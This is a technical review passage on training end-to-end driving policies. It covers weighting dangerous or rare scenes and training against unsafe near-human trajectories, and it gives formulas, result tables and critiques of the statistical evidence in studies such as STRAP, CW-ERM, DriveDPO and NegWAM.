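Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Instead of multiplying each scene's loss by its weight, a developer can draw scene $i$ with probability $w_i/\sum_j w_j$, so that a scene with a weight of 5 is drawn five times as often as one with a weight of 1. Averaged over many batches, the gradient points in the same direction with both methods.

Giving a rare scene a weight of 50 causes occasional, very large updates, while drawing it 50 times as often spreads its effect over many ordinary updates. *CW-ERM* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) repeats scenes instead of weighting them because repetition is more stable.

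If a fraction $f$ of scenes has weight $w$ and the rest have weight 1, those scenes make up $wf/(wf+1-f)$ of the total weight. A weight of 10 raises a manoeuvre found in 1.5% of scenes to 13% of the total weight, but raises one found in 0.01% of scenes to only 0.1%. Raising the rarer manoeuvre to 13% would take a weight of about 1,500.

### Keeping the average weight at 1

Suppose a batch contains three routine scenes, each with a loss of 0.2, and one dangerous scene with a loss of 0.4. The plain average is 0.25. If the dangerous scene gets a weight of 5, the weighted sum divided by four is 0.65.

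The average weight in this batch is 2. Dividing every weight by 2 gives 0.5 for each routine scene and 2.5 for the dangerous one, and the loss becomes 0.325. The dangerous scene counts five times as much as a routine one in both versions, but the gradient is twice as large without the division. In plain gradient descent, that is the same as doubling the learning rate, so a developer who skips the division can't tell whether a change in results comes from the weights or from the larger updates.

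The Adam optimiser rescales each step, which cancels most of the effect of multiplying the whole loss by a constant. It doesn't correct for a change in the balance between loss terms. If the weights double the imitation loss and leave a collision term unchanged, the collision term's $\lambda$ is in effect halved.

*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) normalises the weights within each batch, while *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does so over the whole training set. In a small batch, the choice affects how much a dangerous scene counts. If two of the four scenes above were dangerous, the average weight would be 3, and each dangerous scene would end up with a weight of 1.67 instead of 2.5. The share of dangerous scenes varies less between large batches, so the difference mostly disappears.

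### Weights from estimated risk

Ning, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *STRAP*, trained a network to predict where vehicles on a highway will be over the next five seconds, and gave risky situations more weight. They calculate two kinds of risk for each neighbouring vehicle, both between 0 and 1. Subjective risk depends on how close the neighbour is now. Objective risk depends on how close the two vehicles are likely to come and how soon:

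$$r^{o}=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{d}{d^{*}}\right)^{\beta_1}\right]\exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{t^{*}}\right)^{\beta_2}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the predicted minimum distance, $t$ is the time until the gap stops narrowing, and the other symbols are constants. Adding up each kind of risk over the neighbours gives $R^s$ and $R^o$, and the weight is

$$\gamma_{\text{risk}}=\max\left[\exp(R^{s}+R^{o})-\beta,\;1\right]$$

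With a $\beta$ of 1, the weight stays at 1 for a total risk of 0.5, then rises to 1.7 for a total of 1, 6.4 for 2 and 19 for 3. Because the risks add up over neighbours, a slow queue of closely spaced cars could get a larger weight than a single car about to cut in. The published formula also doesn't normalise the weights.

Ning and colleagues tested the weighting on NGSIM, a dataset of US highway traffic, and grouped the scenes by how soon a collision threatened. The table gives the prediction error in metres:

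| Threatened collision | STDAN (earlier model) | STRAP, unweighted | STRAP, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 s | 4.11 | 3.61 | 3.53 |
| Within 2 s | 3.50 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Within 3 s | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Within 5 s | 2.22 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| None | 2.01 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

The weighting helped most in the riskier scenes and did no harm in the safe ones, but the largest improvement was 10 centimetres, or 3%. In the riskiest group, STRAP beat the earlier model by 58 centimetres, of which 8 came from the weights and the rest from other parts of the design. STRAP predicts other vehicles' paths and doesn't drive, so it is unclear whether such a small gain would prevent any collisions.

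### Weights from rare manoeuvres

Sudhakar and colleagues, at Qualcomm, weight scenes by what the human driver did next. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which combines camera images, the car's motion and the route in a language model and then outputs a trajectory. Hard braking occurs in only about 1.5% of their frames and starting from rest in about 2.8%. Two sets of triggers pick out such frames from the recorded trajectory:

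- **Braking:** at least half a second of deceleration above 1.5 m/s², any moment above 3 m/s², or a drop in speed of more than 30%.
- **Accelerating:** sustained acceleration from rest, any moment above 2.5 m/s², or a gain in speed of more than 2 m/s.

Rarer triggers have larger weights. The method multiplies the largest active weight in one set by the largest in the other and caps the product at 15. Stopping and then starting again at the same junction therefore gets more weight than either alone. Including acceleration matters because a policy trained only to brake better might stop well and then fail to start moving again.

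Weighting alone reduced the average error over three seconds from 0.274 to 0.264 metres in scenes with a traffic light or stop line, and from 0.268 to 0.259 metres elsewhere. Sudhakar and colleagues break the results down by manoeuvre only for a version that also learned to recognise traffic lights and stop lines. These are its errors over five seconds, in metres:

| Recorded manoeuvre | At lights or stop lines | Elsewhere |
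|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.978 → 0.859 (−12%) | 1.064 → 0.929 (−13%) |
| Accelerating | 1.094 → 1.023 (−6%) | 1.147 → 1.012 (−12%) |
| Sharp turn | 1.269 → 1.174 (−8%) | 1.392 → 1.238 (−11%) |
| All scenes | 0.729 → 0.657 (−10%) | 0.695 → 0.624 (−10%) |

Braking improved a little more than the average, but accelerating at lights improved less. Sharp turns, which no trigger targets, improved about as much as the targeted manoeuvres. If the weights mainly helped with rare braking and accelerating, the gains should be more concentrated there. Recognition training alone also reduced the three-second error at lights more than weighting did, to 0.255 metres.

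The results at red lights are similar. Recognition training alone reduced the share of plans that overran the stop line from 7.3% to 6.8%, and adding the weights left it at 6.8%. The weights did reduce the error in speed at the stop line, from 0.773 to 0.712 m/s. False stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 4.0% with recognition training and fell only to 3.9% after adding the weights. These are all open-loop results without uncertainty estimates.

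A policy trained with both changes on about 70% of the recordings matched the ordinary policy on most measures. At this scale, the two changes together therefore helped about as much as 40% more data would, though the study doesn't show how much of that came from the weights.

### Weights from the policy's own failures

A scene that looks dangerous may be one the policy already handles well. Kumar and colleagues, at Woven Planet, therefore let a first policy show which scenes it finds difficult:

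1. They train a policy by ordinary imitation and stop early, after 10 or 20 passes through the data, so that it still makes plenty of mistakes.
2. They run it in closed-loop simulation on the training scenes and record where it fails, for instance by hitting something.
3. They repeat those scenes up to 50 times each in the training data and train a new policy from the start for 40 passes.

The simulator only has to detect a collision, so the method needs no gradient from it. Kumar and colleagues used 180 hours of driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto for training and another 60 hours for testing. The table counts failed test scenes:

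| Training | Front collisions | Side collisions | Rear collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 67 | 97 | 114 |
| With altered starting positions | 14 | 55 | 34 |
| Also repeating front collisions | 9 | 52 | 38 |
| Also repeating side collisions | 11 | 47 | 31 |
| Also repeating all three types | 11 | 50 | 28 |

Kumar and colleagues report improvements of about 35% on some measures, which matches the drop from 14 front collisions to 9. A difference of five is about what chance alone would produce with counts this small, and the published 95% intervals, 8 to 24 and 5 to 17, overlap heavily. The three columns total 103 collisions without repeating failures and between 89 and 103 for the six versions that repeat them. All the differences are in a plausible direction, but the evidence that repeating failures helps is weak. Altering the starting positions, much as ChauffeurNet did, had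 a far larger effect.

Repetition also has a limit. Side collisions on separate validation scenes fell as the repetition factor rose to 50, and increased beyond that.

Ma and colleagues, at the carmaker Chery, update each training scene's weight during training. After each pass through the data, they score the policy's plan and the human's path in every scene. Before normalisation, a scene's weight in the next pass is 2 if the human's PDMS is more than 0.01 higher (on the scale from 0 to 1), and 1 otherwise.

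They trained with and without these weights, making five passes over 92,772 scenes, and tested on 12,146 scenes. The weights raised the PDMS from 85.863 to 86.462. Both versions used the same single training seed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.6-point gain could be due to chance in training.

The gain may also have little to do with danger. Progress accounts for 5/12 of the weighted average in the PDMS, so making 2.4 percentage points less progress than the human's plan is enough to double a scene's weight, the same increase as for a crash. Ma and colleagues publish only the overall score for this comparison, so the improvement could be in progress, road compliance or collisions.

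Most of the advantage disappeared in the complete system, which adds two networks that correct the plan. It scored only 0.03 points more than an earlier complete system built on a policy trained with a plain L1 loss, and the 95% interval ran from −0.34 to 0.41. The two systems differed in other ways too, but later corrections may fix many of the same scenes that the weights do. (Ma and colleagues also tested added safety penalties, which is a separate experiment.)

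### Six weighting schemes compared

*Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) is the most direct comparison of ways to choose weights. It used offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from recorded driving and a reward function. Waymo has applied a related idea to reinforcement learning in simulation by training on its hardest scenes.

Guillen-Perez scored the recordings in three ways. Danger rules combine measures such as sudden braking, converging paths and closeness to the road edge. Disagreement measures how much five simple imitation policies, each trained on a different 80% of the data, differ in their chosen actions. Rarity measures how unusual the human's acceleration and steering were. Each score determined how often training drew either single moments or whole scenes. These are the collision rates in closed-loop simulation:

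| Basis for the weights | Single moments | Whole scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Danger rules | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Rarity | 6.5% | 9.0% |

Without weighting, the collision rate was 16.0%, or 14.0% with an added imitation term. All six weighting schemes had lower collision rates than both, and more of their runs reached the destination (72% to 81%, compared with at most 64.5% without weighting), so the policies didn't avoid collisions just by being overcautious. Weighting single moments worked better than weighting whole scenes in all three comparisons, perhaps because most of a dangerous scene is still ordinary driving.

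These effects are much larger than those in the imitation studies, but the ranking of the schemes is less certain. Guillen-Perez reports testing on 1,000 scenes, yet every published rate is a multiple of 0.5%, as you would expect from 200 scenes. With 200 scenes, the two best schemes would have had 11 and 13 collisions, which is not a meaningful difference. The unweighted policy would have had 28 to 32, so the benefit of weighting would still be fairly clear.

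### Why the effect can fade

Once a large network matches the human driver in every training scene, little error remains for the weights to penalise, as with the asymmetric losses. But many different networks could match the human in training and behave differently on new roads, so the weights might still influence which one training finds.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on image and text classifiers. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the networks chose the favoured class more often. After many passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs.

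Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for squared error, which is closer to trajectory imitation. Suppose, for example, that a model has three parameters, all starting at zero. The first determines its plan in a dangerous training scene, the second its plan in a routine one, and the third affects only scenes that aren't in the training data. A larger weight on the dangerous scene makes the first parameter reach its target sooner. But the first two parameters both eventually reach their targets and the third stays at zero, so the weights don't change the final model.

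The proof extends this to very wide neural networks trained until their error is close to zero. It also covers methods that change the example weights during training, including many that focus on the worst-performing group. Real driving networks have finite width and more complicated designs, so the proof is a reason for doubt but doesn't settle what happens in practice.

Repeating scenes doesn't avoid the problem, because giving a scene a whole-number weight is equivalent to including that many copies of it, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class did have a lasting effect, but a developer who removes routine scenes also loses whatever the policy could have learned from them.

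### When weights still matter

The simplest way to keep the effect is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to separate the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same point. The model also suggests setting weights by the square root of rarity, so a manoeuvre 100 times rarer than another would need 10 times the weight, rather than 100.

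Training of driving policies may well stop early enough for the weights to still matter. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect took over 100 passes through the data to settle in a text model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four. CARE-Drive used five passes, STRAP 12 and CW-ERM 40. A developer can check this by measuring the trained policy's error on its dangerous training scenes. If that error is already close to zero, raising the weights further is unlikely to help.

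Regularisation, which discourages large parameter values, can also preserve some of the effect of the extra weight. According to a proof by Zhai and colleagues, it must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. In experiments, Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a common form, restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small repeat of their work, found the same for cats and dogs, but not when one class was much rarer than the other.

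Changing the loss is another option for classifiers. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained mathematically why importance weights lose their effect under the standard classification loss. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to how quickly that loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. A loss that shrinks more slowly kept the weights effective and improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. Such a loss could suit policies that choose from a list of trajectories, but nobody has shown that it makes them safer.

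Weights also matter if a model can't fit all the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this in networks where only the last layer is retrained, which leaves too few adjustable parameters to separate every example.

Weights can also matter because people drive differently in situations that look alike. Suppose nine drivers in ten continue at 15 m/s and one slows to 5 m/s, and nothing in the policy's inputs explains the difference. The plan that minimises squared error is the average, 14 m/s. Giving the driver who slows down a weight of 9 changes the best plan to 10 m/s. Giving all ten drivers the same weight, however large, would leave it at 14 m/s.

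Weights based on the human's manoeuvre, as in RedLight-VLA, can therefore make the policy more cautious. This could cause needless braking, because some of the drivers it copies may have slowed down for a reason that the cameras missed. Weights based only on the situation can't make the policy more cautious if the network has enough capacity and data. They help by directing training towards scenes where the policy still makes avoidable mistakes.

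The same calculation applies to policies that generate trajectories from random noise, such as DiffusionDrive. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) and *Fenchel Tilting* (2026) show that weighting the loss of such a model is equivalent to training it on data where the heavily weighted examples are more common. In the example above, half of the generated trajectories would slow down, instead of one in ten. This result describes the ideal model for a whole distribution, so it is consistent with the earlier theory. A network that memorises a limited set of recordings, each with slightly different images, could still learn one path for each recording and ignore the weights.

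### Too few examples, wrong labels and poor demonstrations

Giving dangerous examples more weight doesn't add information to the training set. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 scenes, NAVSIM's training set contains about ten examples of it. Giving each a weight of 1,000 makes the policy fit those ten more closely, but if they all show a cyclist coming from the left, the policy still gets no examples of one coming from the right.

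Generating new scenes is one alternative. *CriticalScenes* (2026) inserted vehicles on threatening paths into 53 reconstructed recordings, producing 979 usable dangerous encounters, each with a path that avoids the collision. Training on them cut SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 28.2%, although the benefit varied between policies.

Different policies also benefit from different scenes. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* used only 50 generated scenes per policy. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points when it trained on scenes made for it, but by only 6.7 points when it trained on scenes made for SparseDrive. This supports choosing examples based on the policy's own failures, as CW-ERM does, although CW-ERM's results are inconclusive.

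Wrong labels are a particular problem for rare events. Suppose 1% of scenes are dangerous, and an automatic check flags 90% of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. More than half of the flagged scenes are then false alarms, and they get the same extra weight as the real dangers.

Kumar and colleagues saw a risk of this with rear collisions, because replayed traffic can't brake for a car that slows down. They report that including rear collisions made results considerably worse, but their figures show little sign of it. Repeating rear collisions as well as front and side ones raised front collisions from 9 to 11, but lowered side collisions from 55 to 50 and rear collisions from 39 to 28. The false labels may also affect the test, so fewer rear collisions in simulation might only mean that the car is less likely to slow down.

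Finally, extra weight helps only if the human's response is worth copying. In an emergency, a driver may brake late or swerve into another lane, and a larger weight would make the policy copy that mistake more closely. CARE-Drive partly avoids this by raising a scene's weight only if the human scored better than the policy, but a human who scored slightly better may still have driven badly.

*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) uses no human demonstrations, because they are scarce in dangerous situations. Its policy learns from scores for a wide range of possible trajectories, including ones no recorded driver took.

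## Training against unsafe alternatives to the human trajectory

Giving a recorded path more weight in training makes the policy copy it more closely, but the recording doesn't show which similar paths would have hit the kerb. A developer can find out by simulating alternatives to the recorded path and checking which ones fail.

The most useful failures to train against are hard negatives, which are trajectories that lie close to the human's path but fail a safety check. A trained policy rarely proposes driving into a building, so teaching it not to adds little. Hard negatives are also common. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched NAVSIM's training scenes for plans that averaged 0.3 to 1 metre from the human's path and scored zero on the Extended PDM Score. They found at least one for 85.8% of the training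 samples.

### Scoring each candidate separately

An early way to use simulated failures was to train the network to predict how a simulator would score each candidate trajectory on a fixed list, which SafeFusion also does. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave the network a separate output for each metric, such as collisions or road compliance. Its loss, which *Hydra-NeXt* (2025) reuses, also keeps the imitation term that SafeFusion drops.

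The weakness of this approach is that the car follows the candidate with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose the network badly overrates eight unsafe candidates out of 8,000. The average error is tiny, but if any of the eight gets a higher estimate than the best safe candidate, the car will follow an unsafe plan.

### One target for the whole list

Shang and colleagues designed DriveDPO to train the choice itself instead of the separate scores. The first stage has four steps:

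1. They group the human trajectories in NAVSIM's training set into 8,192 representative candidates.
2. They simulate each candidate in each scene and record its PDMS. For 103,000 scenes, that is about 840 million short simulations.
3. They measure each candidate's distance from the human's path and convert the distances into similarities that add up to 1 across the list.
4. They combine similarity and PDMS into a target probability for each candidate.

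The target is

$$p_i=\frac{\text{Sim}_i^{\,0.1}\times\text{PDMS}_i^{\,1.0}}{\sum_j \text{Sim}_j^{\,0.1}\times\text{PDMS}_j^{\,1.0}}$$

Suppose a safe candidate has a PDMS of 0.9 and a similarity to the human trajectory of 0.01, while an unsafe one has a PDMS of 0.09 and a similarity of 0.04. The numerators are $0.9\times0.01^{0.1}=0.568$ and $0.09\times0.04^{0.1}=0.065$, so the safe candidate gets about 8.7 times the target probability. Without the exponent of 0.1 on similarity, the ratio would be only 2.5.

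The exponents determine how much extra distance from the human's path a better score can offset. Moving a candidate 1 metre further from it at all eight waypoints lowers the candidate's target by about 25%, the same effect as a fall in PDMS from 0.9 to 0.68. A candidate with a PDMS of zero gets a target of zero, however close it is to the human's path.

Training then moves the policy's probabilities $\pi_i$ towards the targets $p_i$ by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The gradient for each candidate's raw score is $\pi_i-p_i$. If the policy gives an unsafe candidate a probability of 0.05 and its target is 0.001, the gradient is 0.049, and a training step lowers the candidate's score. Raising one candidate's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

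Shang and colleagues tested the parts of this target on NAVSIM:

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Road compliance | Progress | Time-to-collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| PDMS only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both, with separate scores | 97.8 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Both, with one target | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

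Adding the PDMS to human similarity raised the overall score by 6.3 points. Most of the gain came from staying on the road and making more progress, while collision compliance improved by only 0.3 points.

The policy trained only on the PDMS had a worse collision record than the one trained only to copy people, even though a collision with another vehicle reduces the PDMS to zero. It fell 4.7 points short of a perfect collision score, compared with 2.4 for the policy that copied people. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving by a policy that ignores human intent. A plausible mechanism is that the highest-scoring plan often goes as far as it can without failing a check, so a small misjudgement by the network makes it fail. Human drivers usually leave more room, so copying them may provide a safety margin that the PDMS doesn't reward.

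### Preference training on pairs

DriveDPO's second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that researchers developed to train language models on choices between two answers. Here the two answers are trajectories. In each scene, Shang and colleagues draw 1,024 trajectories from the policy's own distribution. The preferred trajectory $a_w$ is the one with the highest target probability. The rejected trajectory $a_l$ is the one closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3:

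$$a_l=\arg\min_{a_i}\lVert a_i-\hat a\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{PDMS}(a_i)<0.3$$

where $\hat a$ is the human's trajectory. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the policy from before this stage, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the policy and its copy are identical, so both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

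The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it falls even when both trajectories become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops more. The lost probability then goes to other candidates, which could also be unsafe. Shang and colleagues limit this by penalising large departures from the fixed copy and by continuing to train on the first-stage target.

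They compared three ways to choose the rejected trajectory:

| Rejected trajectory | No at-fault collision | Road compliance | Progress | Time-to-collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Lowest target probability | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe and closest to the preferred one | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Unsafe and closest to the human's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

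Preference training raised the PDMS by 1.2 points in total, but not all of that gain comes from unsafe near-human examples. Rejecting the candidate with the lowest target, which is usually an obviously bad plan, already gave 0.5 points. The second stage also makes ten extra passes through the data, and Shang and colleagues don't report a policy that spent those passes on the first-stage loss alone, so some of the 0.5 points may come from the extra training.

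The fairest estimate of the gain from the near-human examples is therefore 0.7 points, the difference between the second and fourth rows. Road compliance rose by 0.6 points (about 70 of the 12,146 test scenes) and progress by 0.8, but collision compliance rose by only 0.1. These figures come from single training runs, so even the 0.7-point gain is uncertain.

The closed-loop evidence is weaker. On Bench2Drive, DriveDPO had a Success Rate of 30.62%, compared with 30.00% for TCP, an older imitation policy, a difference of between one and two of the 220 routes. DriveDPO's Driving Score was 62.02 and TCP's was 59.90, a gap well within the variation between runs of the same model. The two policies also differ throughout, and Shang and colleagues didn't test DriveDPO without preference training on Bench2Drive, so these results provide almost no evidence about whether the unsafe examples helped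 there.

### Pushing the plan away

Many policies compute waypoints directly, so they have no list of probabilities to adjust. For these policies, a developer can add a repulsion loss, which falls as the plan moves away from an unsafe trajectory.

In *ReWorld*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a world action model against unsafe plans. This type of network learns to predict future video of the road and uses the same internal features to plan. For each training scene, a trajectory generator produced 64 plans, with settings that increased their variety, and the NAVSIM simulator gave each plan a PDMS. Of the plans that scored below 0.6, the one closest to the human's became the scene's negative example.

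ReWorld's threshold of 0.6 includes much more than crashes. A plan that fails the time-to-collision check scores at most 7/12, or 0.583, so every near miss falls below the threshold. A car that stays parked for no reason does too, because its progress score of zero also limits it to 0.583. ReWorld therefore sometimes trains the policy away from excessive caution. DriveDPO's threshold of 0.3 excludes the parked car and most near misses. Zhang and colleagues required a score of exactly zero, which in practice means that the plan hits a road user, leaves the road, drives against traffic or runs a red light.

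ReWorld's repulsion loss is minus the average difference between the plan and the negative example, compared step by step in movement and heading. ReWorld multiplies this loss by a weight $\lambda$ of 0.04, and the ordinary imitation loss keeps the plan near the human's path.

A simplified example shows why too much repulsion is harmful. Let $x$ be the plan's distance in metres to the left of the human's path, with an imitation loss of $x^2$, and let the unsafe trajectory run half a metre to the right. For plans to the left of the unsafe trajectory, the total loss is

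$$x^2-\lambda\,(x+0.5)$$

which is smallest at $x=\lambda/2$. A weight of 0.1 shifts the plan 5 centimetres to the left. A weight of 2 shifts it a whole metre, possibly into the next lane, where nothing in the loss accounts for oncoming traffic. The shift would be the same if the unsafe trajectory were 5 metres away instead of half a metre, because this loss never stops pushing.

Repulsion alone raised ReWorld's PDMS from 89.1 to 89.8. A separate change to how the planner uses video features raised it to 89.5, and the two together raised it to 90.4. Xia and colleagues also tried different repulsion weights with the video-feature change in place. A weight of 0.02 gave 89.4, 0.03 gave 89.6 and 0.04 gave 90.4, while larger weights did worse.

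Extra training doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the policy with a weight of 0.02 had the same extra training with half the repulsion and didn't improve. But the jump of 0.8 points between 0.03 and 0.04 is suspiciously abrupt for such a small change in weight, so it could be partly chance. A developer using a slightly different weight might see little benefit.

### Adding a margin

NegWAM, the planner that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, stops pushing once the plan is far enough from the unsafe trajectory. Let $a$ be the average distance between the unsafe trajectory and the human's, and $d$ the average distance between the unsafe trajectory and the plan. The repulsion loss is

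$$\max(0,\;0.9\,a-d)$$

If the unsafe trajectory is 0.5 metres to the right of the human's, the repulsion loss is zero whenever the plan is at least 0.45 metres from the unsafe trajectory. A plan that copies the human exactly has no repulsion loss, so the human's path remains the best plan however heavily that loss is weighted. If the plan drifts 10 centimetres to the right, the loss is 0.05, while the same drift to the left adds none. The penalty is therefore asymmetric, and the direction it treats as dangerous changes from scene to scene, which isn't possible with a fixed rule such as penalising late stops more heavily.

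The margin also grows with the distance between the unsafe trajectory and the human's. If the two are 0.6 metres apart, a fixed margin of 0.3 metres would not penalise a plan that had drifted almost halfway towards the unsafe trajectory. A fixed margin of 0.8 metres would penalise even the human's own path.

The price is that this loss, like the collision terms described earlier, does nothing once the policy copies the human perfectly in training.

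To find unsafe trajectories, Zhang and colleagues first tried sampling eight plans per scene from the policy itself, but these differed by only 2 centimetres on average. They instead used an existing list of 16,000 trajectories, kept those within a metre of the human's path and simulated them to see which failed. Training draws up to 16 of these failures per scene at random. Their median distance from the human's path is 0.80 metres, and only about 9% are closer than half a metre, so many of them are not very close to what the human did.

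A fixed list can't cover every dangerous manoeuvre. BeyondDrive, a method that Wang, Hua and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026, generates failures for each scene instead, then filters them by safety and closeness to the human's path. ReWorld generates its 64 plans using the same method.

NegWAM also uses each failure to train a temporary branch of the network. The branch receives the current camera image together with either the human's trajectory or an unsafe one, and learns to give the human's a higher score. It shares most of its parameters with the planner, so what it learns about which plans suit a scene can also affect planning. Zhang and colleagues remove the branch after training, so it adds no computation when the car is driving.

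### What repulsion changed in NegWAM

Zhang and colleagues included the control that DriveDPO lacks, a policy with the same extra training but no unsafe examples. They tested on navhard, NAVSIM v2's set of difficult scenes:

| Version | Extended PDM Score |
|---|---|
| Before extra training | 37.7 |
| Extra training only | 38.2 |
| With repulsion | 39.1 |
| With the scoring branch | 38.8 |
| With both | 40.4 |

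The unsafe examples therefore added 2.2 points beyond the effect of extra training. This figure is probably too high, because NAVSIM v2 has no separate validation set and Zhang and colleagues published their comparison of settings on navhard itself. They varied the learning rate and the weights of the two new losses, one at a time, and the settings they adopted scored best in every case. The six alternatives scored between 39.0 and 39.8. Their average of 39.3 is still above the control, but by about 1.1 points instead of 2.2.

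The same caution applies to the comparison with BeyondDrive, which scored 38.8 when Zhang and colleagues added it to their own network. They used its original code and negative examples but don't report a similar search for its best settings on that network.

The individual scores show a clearer pattern, in which road compliance improved but collision compliance barely changed. In the first stage of navhard, NegWAM raised road compliance from 88.7 to 94.4 compared with DriveWAM, the model without the unsafe examples, while collision compliance fell from 96.8 to 96.6. In the second stage, road compliance rose from 75.8 to 78.0 and collision compliance fell from 79.5 to 79.2. The collision score also fell on the ordinary test set, from 98.4 to 98.1. ReWorld's complete method raised road compliance from 97.1 to 98.2 and collision compliance only from 99.0 to 99.1. Near-human examples had a similar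 effect in DriveDPO.

All three methods improved road-keeping but left collisions almost unchanged, which may be due to how they choose examples. A plan within a metre of the human's can easily put a wheel over a kerb, and the kerb does not move. Whether the plan hits another car also depends on timing and relative speed, which average distance captures poorly, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

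They also tested NegWAM in HUGSIM, the closed-loop simulator of reconstructed streets, without further training. Its overall score, which combines route completion with safety and comfort, rose from 27.2 to 30.6. But the improvement came entirely from the easy scenes:

| HUGSIM difficulty | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |

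The method is meant to make driving safer in dangerous situations, so this is the opposite of the intended result. The declines may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit where the danger is greatest.

Zhang and colleagues published a failure that shows a limit of using unsafe examples close to the human trajectory. NegWAM drove straight into a stopped car that the human driver had overtaken on the left, while DriveWAM slowed down and avoided the collision. Driving straight on is probably more than a metre from an overtaking path on average, so a search for failures near the human's path would tend to miss it. The policy can learn to avoid overtaking badly without learning that neither overtaking nor braking is worse.

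### Correcting overrated plans

Some recent policies generate a modest number of candidates and then score them, which brings back the problem of overrated plans. *FPD-Drive* (2026), from the carmaker NIO and two universities, generates 64 candidates and corrects the scores of unsafe ones that rank too highly. During training, it pairs each of these with the nearest safe candidate in the same scene. For the check that the unsafe plan failed, the extra loss is

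$$\log\left(1+\exp(1-\ell^{+}+\ell^{-})\right)$$

where $\ell^{+}$ and $\ell^{-}$ are the network's raw safety scores for the safe and unsafe plan. If the network gives the safe plan 2 and the unsafe one 3, the loss is 2.13. Once the safe plan leads by 3, it is only 0.13. A second term raises the scores of safe plans that the network underrates, meaning those whose estimated probability of passing a check is below 0.9.

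The study reports how often the chosen plan scored zero for collisions or road compliance, which is more informative here than the PDMS:

| Correction | Unsafe cases | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91% | 94.7 |
| Lower overrated unsafe plans | 1.77% | 94.8 |
| Raise underrated safe plans | 1.89% | 94.7 |
| Both | 1.35% | 94.9 |

On 12,146 test scenes, lowering the ratings of overrated plans prevented about 17 of 232 failures, and raising the ratings of underrated ones prevented about two. Doing both prevented 68. The two changes could reinforce each other, because lowering a bad plan's rating helps only if a good plan replaces it. But an interaction this large between two small effects should be checked with repeated training runs, which the study doesn't report.

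The PDMS barely reflects this improvement. The number of serious failures fell by 29%, but the average score rose by only 0.2 points. Moving 68 scenes from zero to a typical score of 95 should raise the average by about 0.5 points, so lower scores in other scenes must have offset roughly 0.3 points of the gain.

### Unsafe examples or the test metric

Each of these methods trains the policy using the same score that is used to evaluate it, or a closely related one. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning what the score rewards, rather than from unsafe examples in particular.

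DriveDPO's full method scored 7.5 points higher than training on human similarity alone. Roughly 6.3 of those points, more than 80%, came from adding the PDMS, which is also the test metric, to the training target. About 0.7 points, or a tenth of the gain, came from choosing unsafe near-human trajectories as examples for the method, which DriveDPO calls Safety DPO.

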